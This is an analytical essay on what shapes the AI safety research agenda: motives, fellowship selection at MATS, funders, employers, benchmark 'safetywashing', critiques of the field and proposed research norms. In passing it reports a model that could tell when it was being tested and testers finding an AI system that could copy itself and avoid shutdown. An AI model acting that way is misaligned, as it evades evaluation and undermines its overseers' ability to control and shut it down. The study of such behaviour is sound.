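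The history of the word "safety" does not settle which side has the better claim to it. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that research on safe algorithms had always used a broad definition and that others were trying to narrow it. Engineers have an older usage that suits neither side perfectly. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) reports that the field of system safety spent decades reducing physical harm to people, property and the environment. That usage would cover extinction but leave out much discrimination.

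Even the broad definition would not cover all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that some of it has aims other than reducing harm, such as securing justice for people whom AI has already harmed or deciding who may legitimately hold power over others.

### Motives, training or forecasts?

No large survey appears to have asked both safety and ethics researchers about their motives, so the evidence comes mainly from what individuals say. Silva and Oduro quote two examples. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called the possibility of AI replacing humans as the most intelligent beings "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

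Both men ranked dangers by size, which someone could do out of fear for their own life or concern for everyone. Their ranking also depends on a forecast, because extinction is the more urgent problem only if it is reasonably likely. Some ethics papers criticize safety research on this point, arguing that people who fear losing control of AI assume it has abilities that real systems often lack.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that safety and ethics researchers study different harms because they forecast different risks. It surveyed 93 researchers from the two fields and interviewed 17 of them. Respondents rated four scenarios, including biased decisions and human extinction. Technical researchers' views of the level of risk largely matched those of governance researchers and of sociotechnical researchers, who study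 AI together with its social setting. If different forecasts explained the divide, these groups should have disagreed more.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one area of research. The risk rating also combined likelihood with severity, so respondents who disagreed about how likely extinction was could still have given it the same rating.

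The survey provides stronger evidence that training explains researchers' methods. Every group valued studies of people more than it practised them, but technical researchers saw less advantage in such studies than sociotechnical researchers did. Technical researchers also rated uncertainty about methods as a greater barrier to studying people, at 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.9 for sociotechnical researchers.

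Resources matter as well. Across all groups, lack of time was the biggest barrier, followed by lack of money. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had planned a study of people that would have cost about $300,000. This difference could keep researchers working on models even if they cared a great deal about the people who use them.

Career motives affected some people strongly. One theorist told Bo et al. that she avoided studies of people because colleagues might think she was doing "'woman' research". A student planned to fit topics they cared about into a thesis that a sceptical supervisor would still see as ordinary AI research. On average, though, respondents rated career effects as a barrier at only 0.9 out of 4.

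Conferences seem to influence which harms people study. At two of the main machine-learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers concern privacy, according to Silva and Oduro. At the two largest ethics conferences, papers are spread more widely across governance, accountability and public participation. Privacy is well suited to mathematical study, which appeals to a machine-learning audience. But researchers also choose conferences to suit their topics, which may explain some of the difference.

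Training and venue explain less about why one machine-learning researcher studies racial bias while a colleague with the same skills studies scheming. Concern for a group may explain some of these choices, and researchers could test this much as Koning and colleagues tested the link between inventors' gender and women's health. Silva and Oduro found 77 papers that name Black communities, all of them in ethics. If teams with Black members were more likely to write such papers than other teams with similar training at the same conferences, a personal connection would be a likely cause. As with the inventors, though, that connection might work through knowledge instead of concern.

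## Do recruiters, employers and funders explain the AI safety agenda better than motives do?

A newcomer to AI safety often takes a course, wins a fellowship, works there under a mentor and then looks for a job. At each step, other people have already decided much of what the newcomer can work on. The people who write courses, choose mentors, hire staff and award grants could therefore produce the same agenda from recruits with quite different motives.

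### Forums, careers advice, forecasts and prizes

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four colleagues argue that the field's recruitment and research reinforce each other. They examined how newcomers take up the field's ideas. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, they analysed web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe AI safety as an epistemic community, the term Adler used for nuclear strategists.

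Ahmed also interviewed people in the field, and said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that many had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or physics and had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours taught them to weigh problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and listed jobs to match. A student who follows this advice enters the field with a view of how AI could cause harm and already knows which employers to consider.

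Forecasts about AGI affect which methods seem worth the time. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." A prize has a more direct effect because its sponsor sets the question.

Ahmed is a critic of the field, and the study doesn't show what these students would have worked on otherwise. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to seek out the forums, so they may have shared these beliefs before they read the same material. Ahmed found most interviewees very earnest, but not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists, and people who joined later often did so for other reasons.

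Some recipients of the field's money knew little about its aims. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that computer science professors had used money from the FTX Future Fund to take a semester off teaching and do research, and that they thought of it as "just a grant that I got from somewhere". The funder's aims could shape their work even if they didn't share them.

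The Future Fund closed in late 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Ahmed had wondered whether the community would dissolve within a year, but it grew. But other funders remained, and ChatGPT came out within weeks of the bankruptcy, so the episode shows only that the field could survive losing one large donor.

### Screening for commitment

Fellowships have become the usual way into technical research, and they are very hard to get. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022. For summer 2026 it made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, although together they should produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026.

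With so many applicants, programmes can select for commitment as well as skill. MATS asks for people who are committed to reducing the risks, "not just a general career in AI". For the summer 2026 programme, it asked applicants to rank the dangers from AI and scored each applicant from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes the score as one way to capture whether people work on AI safety "for the right reasons".

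Mentors shortlisted 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth of scores, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. If you picked one shortlisted applicant and one who wasn't shortlisted at random, the shortlisted one would have the higher score about 65% of the time. The number of kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in predicted shortlisting barely better than chance, at about 53% on the same measure.

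This score measures beliefs about danger rather than motives. An ambitious applicant can learn the expected order, and someone who is terrified of AI can disagree with it. A high score may also simply reflect knowledge of the field, which mentors would value anyway.

Selecting people by their beliefs can hide an effect of motives. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme, half of them mainly to prevent a catastrophe and half mainly for their careers. In the first group, 80% give the expected ranking, and in the second, 40% do. If the programme considers only people who give that ranking, it will choose from 400 people in the first group and 200 in the second.

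| | Applicants who give the expected ranking | People considered who give it |
|---|---|---|
| Want to prevent a catastrophe | 80% | 100% |
| Want a career | 40% | 100% |

Motives strongly predict a person's threat model among applicants, but not at all among the people considered. Someone who surveyed the fellows would find that people with different motives agreed about the main danger, and might wrongly conclude that motives had never mattered.

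### Mentors bring the topics

In winter 2023–24, MATS chose its mentors before selecting fellows to meet the mentors' requirements. It judged potential mentors partly by how much their research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk and by what trusted experts thought of it. The number of places also depended on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors, so funders could influence the mix of topics before any fellows arrived.

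Many applicants are willing to work on more than one topic. In summer 2026, 804 people got as far as applying to particular mentors. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* reports that 604 applied to at least one interpretability mentor and 699 to at least one who tests models for dangerous capabilities, so at least 499 applied to both (604 + 699 − 804). They may still have had a favourite topic but applied widely because competition was strong. A general wish to reduce the risks from AI would also leave someone open to several topics.

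Mentors then chose partly by skill. Among people with similar scores for their other skills, an applicant one standard deviation better at mathematics had about 3.2 times the odds of making an interpretability shortlist. The same advantage multiplied the odds by only about 1.2 for work on controlling and overseeing AI, and made little difference for tests of dangerous capabilities. These estimates are rough because mentors in each area shortlisted only 41 to 60 people. Still, two applicants equally afraid of AI could end up working on different problems because one is better at mathematics.

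Chance also affects whom mentors select. In three earlier rounds, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows (MATS, 2026). Some applicants mentors reject would probably have done just as well as those they accept.

### What employers ask for

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations strongly preferred "Iterators", who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. MATS contrasts them with "Connectors", who create new lines of research. In a reply to a reader, MATS said most organisations start with one Connector who has an agenda, "and everyone else iterates". If so, a founder's motives can affect a whole organisation's research, while most staff choose only among the projects on offer.

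The field also lacks senior people to supervise juniors. Employers therefore look for recruits who need little help, and they give more weight to recommendations from researchers they know than to publications or interviews. The shortage probably makes it harder for newcomers to pursue unusual ideas, because someone senior has to judge whether the idea is good, which takes more of their time than fitting the newcomer into an existing project.

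The preference for Iterators may not last. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study, and has not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report held up.

Job advertisements show how the work differs between employers. The 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 advertisements for AI safety and security jobs between March 2023 and March 2026. Of these, 43% listed research skills among the main requirements and 24% listed policy skills.

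| Employer | Advertisements | Research | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 229 | 86% | 22% |
| Non-profits | 440 | 47% | 30% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 48% | 55% |
| AI companies | 645 | 37% | 14% |

AI companies asked for information security in 49% of their advertisements, more often than they asked for research. If companies hire more people while universities hire fewer, the field will do more security work, even if recruits' motives stay the same. But the advertisements describe skills rather than research problems, and they come from 80,000 Hours, which lists only jobs it thinks could do a lot of good. The UK AI Security Institute placed more than half of the advertisements from public institutions.

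In 2025, 80,000 Hours also surveyed 38 leaders in the field, who had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). Commitment to the cause is not on this list, perhaps because so many juniors have it. For senior operations posts, however, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that employers want both experience and commitment but mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors".

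### How interpretability rose and changed

Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Wiblin, who interviews researchers for 80,000 Hours. In winter 2023–24, 52% of presentations by MATS fellows featured it.

Newcomers to interpretability research had practical reasons to choose it. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, the researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks attributed the surge of interest to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He is a critic who considers the enthusiasm misguided and leads an organisation with a different agenda. His explanation doesn't rule out motive, because many newcomers may have joined believing that people can't trust an AI system they don't understand.

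MATS decided that it had too much interpretability research and planned to shift the balance. It had about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, and worried that supporting too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally steer the whole field. By summer 2026, only 8 of the 34 research streams in its analysis of technical mentors were on interpretability. That figure can't be compared directly with the share of presentations, and it leaves out Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher who selects fellows separately.

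Applicants were still interested in interpretability. Its 8 streams attracted 604 people, almost as many as the 627 who applied to the 13 streams on control and oversight. Mentors shortlisted 41 people for interpretability and 59 for control and oversight. The supply of mentors seems to have limited the number of new interpretability researchers more than newcomers' preferences did.

Leaders in interpretability then changed their aims. The interpretability team Nanda runs at Google DeepMind had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team now prefers problems "on the critical path to AGI going well" and measures progress on tasks with clear results.

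Nanda gave technical reasons for the change. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work with a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested. Researchers got better results from simply adjusting the model's internal activity than from more complex methods. Nanda also told 80,000 Hours about becoming "a big convert to probes", simple programs that detect particular information inside a model.

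The team still wants AGI to go well, so a change of motive doesn't explain the new agenda. New evidence about which methods work explains it better. A company also has reason to prefer results it can use soon, but we can't tell from Nanda's account how much that mattered. As a mentor, Nanda can pass the new approach on to fellows who have never tried the old one.

### When a safety score measures capability

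Institutions also influence which measures count as progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything different from a model's general ability. They collected 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these results on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

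They then compared the models' order on this score with their order on a safety benchmark. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which, when there are no ties, is:

correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. Suppose two lists rank five models in the same order, except that the top two swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. A correlation of 1 would mean the two lists were identical.

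Two of the benchmarks measure how much people like a model's answers, which companies often treat as a sign of alignment. Ren and colleagues also compared scores on them with the amount of computing used to train each model.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The average correlation between the capability tests was 0.68, so MT-Bench followed general ability as closely as an ordinary capability test does. A company could therefore raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model, without any research aimed at safety. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such improvements as progress on safety.

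A high correlation means that a benchmark's score tends to improve anyway as models become more capable, so dedicated safety researchers may have less to add, even if the quality it measures is important. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test can measure something unrelated to either capability or safety. The results come from models available in 2024, and the figures for newer ones could differ.

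The study shows how a workplace can make motives hard to see, though it doesn't examine them directly. An employee who wants to prevent a catastrophe and one who wants to sell a better chatbot could both work on making answers more popular, and the MT-Bench score would rise in either case.

### Grants, salaries and company approval

A small number of people control most of the charitable money. Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups that work on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, which it also funds. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy all fund MATS. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that only a few dozen people worldwide make grants in the field. These grantmakers' beliefs could easily affect the agenda more than those of 2,000 fellowship applicants.

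Newcomers have less to lose by changing topic than the medical researchers Myers studied, and many were willing to enter AI safety for little money. When MATS asked former fellows about its stipend, 35% said they would have taken part without one, and the average minimum they would have accepted was $2,160 a month. MATS then set the stipend at $4,800. However, the programme also offered free housing and useful contacts, and anyone who stayed away because the stipend was too low would not have been surveyed.

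Pay can be far higher later on. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill writes that a technical safety researcher at some employers could start on around $1 million a year, including shares, in an exciting, high-status job. Public campaigners earn much less and attract more hostility. MacAskill also lists subjects with almost no fellowships or organisations, such as the welfare of AI systems and the danger that a few people will use AI to seize power. Someone who cares about these problems may still work in technical safety because jobs are available there.

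AI companies can also influence research after they hire people. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff reviewed papers for anything unflattering. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on," the employee said. This is only one anonymous account, and Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but thought staying insulated might be harder now.

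Companies also help to train people they don't employ. MATS says fellows in its summer 2026 programme could work with Anthropic's Alignment Science team, non-profits or the UK AI Security Institute. Company researchers can therefore pass on their agendas to people who later work elsewhere. That may be one reason so many safety papers at conferences are about interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training, though independent researchers have their own reasons to choose those topics.

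### A wider intake

Early recruits often came through effective altruism, but fewer newcomers now need that route. MacAskill reports that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups at universities. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. If recruits' motives determined the agenda, such a large change in who wants to join should have changed the research too.

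Selection makes this hard to test. A programme that takes one applicant in 20 can keep choosing similar people even if its applicant pool changes completely. The topics on offer can also change for reasons unrelated to recruits' motives. For autumn 2026, MATS added tracks in biosecurity and in founding and building up organisations. Applicants could choose these tracks only because the organisers had created them, though the organisers may have been responding to what applicants wanted.

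A sudden increase in money would be a better test. Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* predicts unprecedented funding from sales of Anthropic and OpenAI shares and from OpenAI's foundation. If the new donors paid for work on AI welfare, and existing researchers moved into it without changing what they say they want, the donors' priorities would be the obvious explanation. If the money went unspent because nobody wanted those jobs, researchers' motives and skills would matter more.

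### Founders and funders have motives too

A funder's decision can also come from a motive. In the earlier example, the funder pays for ten posts in evaluations and ten in interpretability, so applicants' motives don't affect the totals. But if the funder chose those totals out of concern for future generations, an impartial motive still shaped the agenda.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked on AI safety and is now a fierce critic of it, makes a similar argument about AI companies. Torres told Hendrix that the desire for profit explains Google's investment in AI, including its 2014 purchase of DeepMind, but not DeepMind's founding. In Torres's account, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded the company because they belonged to a movement that expected superintelligence to be the most important event in human history.

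Torres goes further and thinks that without such ideas, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". This claim is hard to test, because other people might have pursued the same technology for money or curiosity. Torres also says that many employees of these companies reject the founders' vision or have never heard of it. They can help carry out an agenda without sharing its motive, as the professors with FTX grants did.

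Institutions don't always preserve their founders' aims. According to Transformer, DeepMind and OpenAI tightened control over what staff could publish from around 2022, as the companies began to sell products and compete harder. Commercial pressure explains the timing better than a change in the founders' motives.

Safety projects that delay a model's release or make it less useful to customers reveal the most about a company's motives. If the company keeps giving such projects staff and computing power as competition grows, its founders' concern about catastrophe has probably survived. If it keeps only the safety work that also improves the product, commercial motives have probably taken over, even if everyone on the safety team joined to prevent a disaster.

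## Does a researcher's motive count against the research?

Critics of AI safety often treat the motives of its founders and funders as a reason to distrust its research. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made the best-known case in a 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. In their view, the ideals behind the drive to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and many of its prejudices survive among the people building AGI. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability.

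TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (the use of technology to radically enhance human beings), effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says "doomers" and accelerationists want much the same future, in which people become digital and colonise space. In Torres's account, the two groups disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru adds that researchers could once ignore these movements, but now find them at the forefront of funding.

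The charge is strongest as a complaint about a lack of independent oversight. If the people who define safety, pay for research on it and judge the results all want AGI to exist one day, they have little reason to ask whether anyone should build it. MIRI is only a partial exception, because it campaigns for a halt but not a permanent ban.

A similar charge is that researchers' careers bias their work. Someone whose grant depends on a danger has reason to exaggerate it, while someone who owns shares in an AI company has reason to play it down.

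### Judging a claim by its origin

The usual reply is that a claim's origin doesn't determine whether it is true, and that arguing otherwise is a fallacy. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) described a norm of "universalism", under which scientists judge claims by impersonal criteria, whoever makes them. At the time, Nazi writers were dismissing the work of non-Aryan scientists as dogmatic and formal. Merton answered that no Nuremberg decree could invalidate the Haber process, a way of making ammonia invented by a chemist of Jewish descent.

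The reply works well for individual findings. Pearson's interest in eugenics did not make his coefficient wrong, and Yule could show, without mentioning eugenics, that it fitted the eye-colour data badly.

Judging research apart from the researcher's motives works less well for a whole agenda. Merton notes in a footnote that a society's culture may lead its scientists to focus on some problems and overlook others, but does not determine which of their answers are valid. Gebru and Torres could therefore be right that a narrow set of ideals has shaped what AI safety studies, even if every paper in the field is correct.

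Part of their case does not depend on origins. According to an abstract on the Center for Genetics and Society's website, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific use, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Navaie (2026), who wants to improve alignment research, similarly concedes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe.

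### When a motive is evidence

A motive matters most when other people have only the researcher's word to go on. When a researcher warns them about a danger, how much they should change their minds depends on how likely the researcher was to give the warning even if the danger were not real.

| Researcher | Would warn if the danger is real | Would warn if it is not | Chance that the danger is real, after the warning |
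|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Needs the danger for a career | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| Would lose by giving the warning | 60% | 2% | 77% |

In the second row, the motive would probably have produced the warning whether or not the danger was real. The warning is therefore almost no evidence either way, and the chance that the danger is real stays close to the original 10%. The third row resembles the warning about mirror bacteria, which came partly from scientists who had hoped to create them.

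It also matters whether different kinds of people have looked at the danger. If a second researcher with no stake independently gives the same warning, the chance that the warning is right rises from 50% to 90%, but it stays at 50% if the second researcher relies on the same untested assumption as the first. A hundred people who all learned about a danger from the same few books may provide little more evidence than one person.

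A researcher's motives matter less once other people can check the work. If several rival teams successfully repeat an experiment, the original researcher's reasons for doing it hardly matter. How much motives matter in a young field therefore depends on how much of its work other people can check, and whether they do.

### Merton: rules that control motives

Merton saw no good evidence that scientists were more honest than other people. He used "disinterestedness" to mean a rule of scientific institutions, not a personal virtue. He thought "a distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives" set science apart. Scientists might want knowledge, fame or the good of humanity, but because other experts would examine their results, it was in their interest to behave as if they were disinterested.

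He also explained when this control fails. Scientists mostly have to convince other scientists, whereas doctors and lawyers can exploit clients who know less. But scientists who deal mainly with the public have more opportunity to evade the rules. Safety fields often address the public directly. Sagan publicised nuclear winter before the scientific paper appeared, and forecasts of extinction from AI reach newspapers and governments without passing through a journal. Other scientists still corrected the nuclear winter estimate within three years because they could build a better climate model. Outsiders have more trouble checking a claim about a company's unreleased AI model.

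Altruists may need as much control as careerists. Bright argues in *On Fraud* that a sincere wish to see the truth spread may increase fraud. For example, a researcher who is certain that a danger is real may dismiss a reassuring experiment as a fluke and leave it out, believing that this will save lives. A colleague who cares only about reputation might publish it for fear of being caught hiding it.

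### Hull: rivals who need reliable results

Hull (1996), in *Why Scientists Behave Scientifically*, sees self-interest as more useful. Scientists want credit, especially the credit they get when others use their work. They usually use each other's results without testing them. When their own research goes wrong, they look for the cause, and if they trace it to someone else's error, that person's reputation suffers. Citations help them assign blame as well as credit. Scientists get little reward for confirming a result but can gain a lot by finding a mistake, especially in a fashionable area.

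Like Kitcher's credit model, this account doesn't require scientists to be selfless, but it does require that what is good for the scientist is also good for science. Hull warns that scientists will make compromises when they also serve government, industry or money. His example is doctors who own CAT scanners, whose patients have twice as many scans as those of doctors with no financial interest in the machines.

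Some AI safety research meets Hull's condition. If a published method for finding deceptive behaviour doesn't work, other teams that build on it will soon notice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its aims partly because simple methods had done better than complex ones. But if someone wrongly claims that a safeguard will hold against superintelligence, rivals' experiments can't fail because of that error until superintelligence exists. The same problem affects plans for pandemics far worse than any on record.

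Safety researchers may also check each other's work too little where checking is possible. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%. Navaie did all the coding and was proposing stricter checks, so a second coder would make the result more convincing. The measure is also harsh on new papers, which can hardly cite replications that other teams have yet to attempt. Navaie gave no comparable figure for mainstream AI, so the pilot study does not show that alignment research is worse.

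Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. Those four were all about robustness or attempts to break models, while the other six were about interpretability or training models with human feedback.

### Longino: critics with different values

Hull's rivals may share an assumption that none of them thinks to question. The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that scientists need criticism from people with different points of view, because personal preferences can influence the background assumptions they use to interpret evidence. The criticism must also go both ways, because if one group only spreads its own view, it produces agreement without objectivity.

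Longino's four conditions are that a community has recognised places for criticism, changes in response to it, shares some standards of judgement, and gives its members roughly equal intellectual authority. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* explains that variety helps because people with different background assumptions are more likely to notice each other's assumptions.

AI safety meets the first condition fairly well, since its members argue constantly on public forums. It does less well on the others, at least in its relations with AI ethics, because researchers in the two fields rarely respond to each other's work. A few dozen grantmakers control most of the charitable money, so authority is unequal too. Selection may also reduce variety before the arguments begin. The ranking score MATS gives applicants may help it find capable people, but it also screens out some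 of those most likely to question the expected order.

Biosecurity came closer to Longino's ideal in its work on mirror life, where most of the scientists changed their minds after working with specialists from other fields.

### What separates worried experts from unworried ones

If motives explained people's views of AI risk, we might expect company employees to be the least alarmed and safety researchers the most. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, allows a rough comparison. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. The table gives their average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

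| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The industry group was the most likely to call the risks overstated, but only slightly more so than the academics, who had less money at stake. It was also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. These answers don't fit the idea that industry researchers play down danger to protect their companies.

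Field emphasises familiarity instead. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems more capable than people, thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. According to the survey's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well and 63% had at most heard of it.

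Familiarity with instrumental convergence is only weakly linked to how overstated people thought the risks were. The correlation is −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some of it may come from the safety researchers, who are both familiar with the idea and worried. There were very few of them, apparently seven, since all nine of their published averages are whole numbers divided by seven. Most of them came through the fellowship that also funded the survey.

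Field also tested whether reading could change people's views. Respondents read one of three warnings about technology or, for comparison, a news article that did not mention existential risk. None of the passages had a statistically significant effect. This result doesn't support the idea that unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern, though a few minutes' reading can't match years of study.

### Eight weeks of argument

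A better test of unfamiliarity would give sceptics plenty of time with the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such a test from April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 experts in the subject who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records. They read, made forecasts and argued online and by video for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

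| Median estimate | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the project | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after the project | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Date when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

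Each group moved slightly towards the other, but many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier tournament, four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, had no material effect on either side's views.

By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so unfamiliarity can't explain most of the remaining gap. The groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and put less trust in long theoretical arguments. The worried group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

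Motives may have contributed. One reader of the results pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster has little to lose by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute also raised the possibility of motivated thinking but did not measure anyone's motives. Participants' views did depend partly on other people's, since one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds.

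AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so both groups might give different answers now. Many of the sceptics said they would respond more to demonstrations than to theory. One example was independent testers finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute estimated that answering one of the best questions it could settle by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap.

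### Possible remedies

Researchers can make their threat models explicit so that others can dispute a particular step instead of a motive. The institute traced much of the disagreement to four issues: when AI will far exceed human abilities, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The groups' final estimates, 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of about 170. If all four issues contributed equally and their effects multiplied, the groups would differ by a factor of only about 3.6 on each (3.6⁴ ≈ 168), which would be much easier to investigate than the overall gap.

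Mixed review panels could help too, if their members have different assumptions as well as different employers. Navaie proposes that a committee made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study and an outside expert decide when researchers may withhold dangerous material. Its members would sign a public record of each restriction and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. This deals with some conflicts of interest, but all three members could share the same assumptions. Longino's account suggests adding someone who doubts the threat model.

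Such a panel can be useful even if its members don't reach agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried the method, about 34% said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's theory holds.

Funding can move people to neglected problems, but the funder then decides which problems count as neglected. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million in 2025 for research areas the foundation had listed with its technical advisers. It welcomed applicants who had barely thought about those areas. That could bring new people into the field without new views of the danger. Gebru's complaint about money would be easier to answer if funders reserved some money for people who want to prove the field wrong.

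Open Philanthropy has shown some interest in connecting opposing groups. Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists a conference for AI safety and AI ethics researchers as an example of an event the foundation might support.

The broadest proposal is the code of eight principles that Navaie published in July 2026. Among other things, researchers would:

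- register their plans in advance and report failures as well as successes
- disclose their funding, conflicts of interest and any special access to models or data
- match the strength of each claim to the evidence
- let an independent team try to break important results
- keep a record of what remains uncertain.

The demands increase with the stakes. Early theoretical work would mainly need to label its conjectures clearly, while a claim used to justify releasing an AI system would have to follow all eight principles.

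The code covers money and access but not hopes or fears. This is sensible, because others can check a funding record. Also, if researchers had to state their motives, their answers would mostly show which motives people in the field find acceptable, as Mills would have predicted.

Navaie also suggests choosing some results by lottery for independent checks. Suppose a researcher gains 1 unit of reputation from an exaggerated claim and loses 15 if a check exposes it. If one claim in ten were checked, the expected loss would be 1.5, which is more than the gain. But a researcher who thinks the exaggeration will help to save humanity might accept the risk, so the lottery would work better against career motives than altruistic ones.

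The code may also require less scrutiny of alarming claims than of reassuring ones. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk would need independent replication or hostile testing. A claim that a new danger exists would often count as ordinary research meant to guide the field. Its authors would have to plan their analysis in advance, report all their results and share the materials needed for replication, but nobody would have to replicate the work. Some difference makes sense, since a false reassurance could be fatal. But a false alarm can also do harm by drawing researchers away from a real danger.
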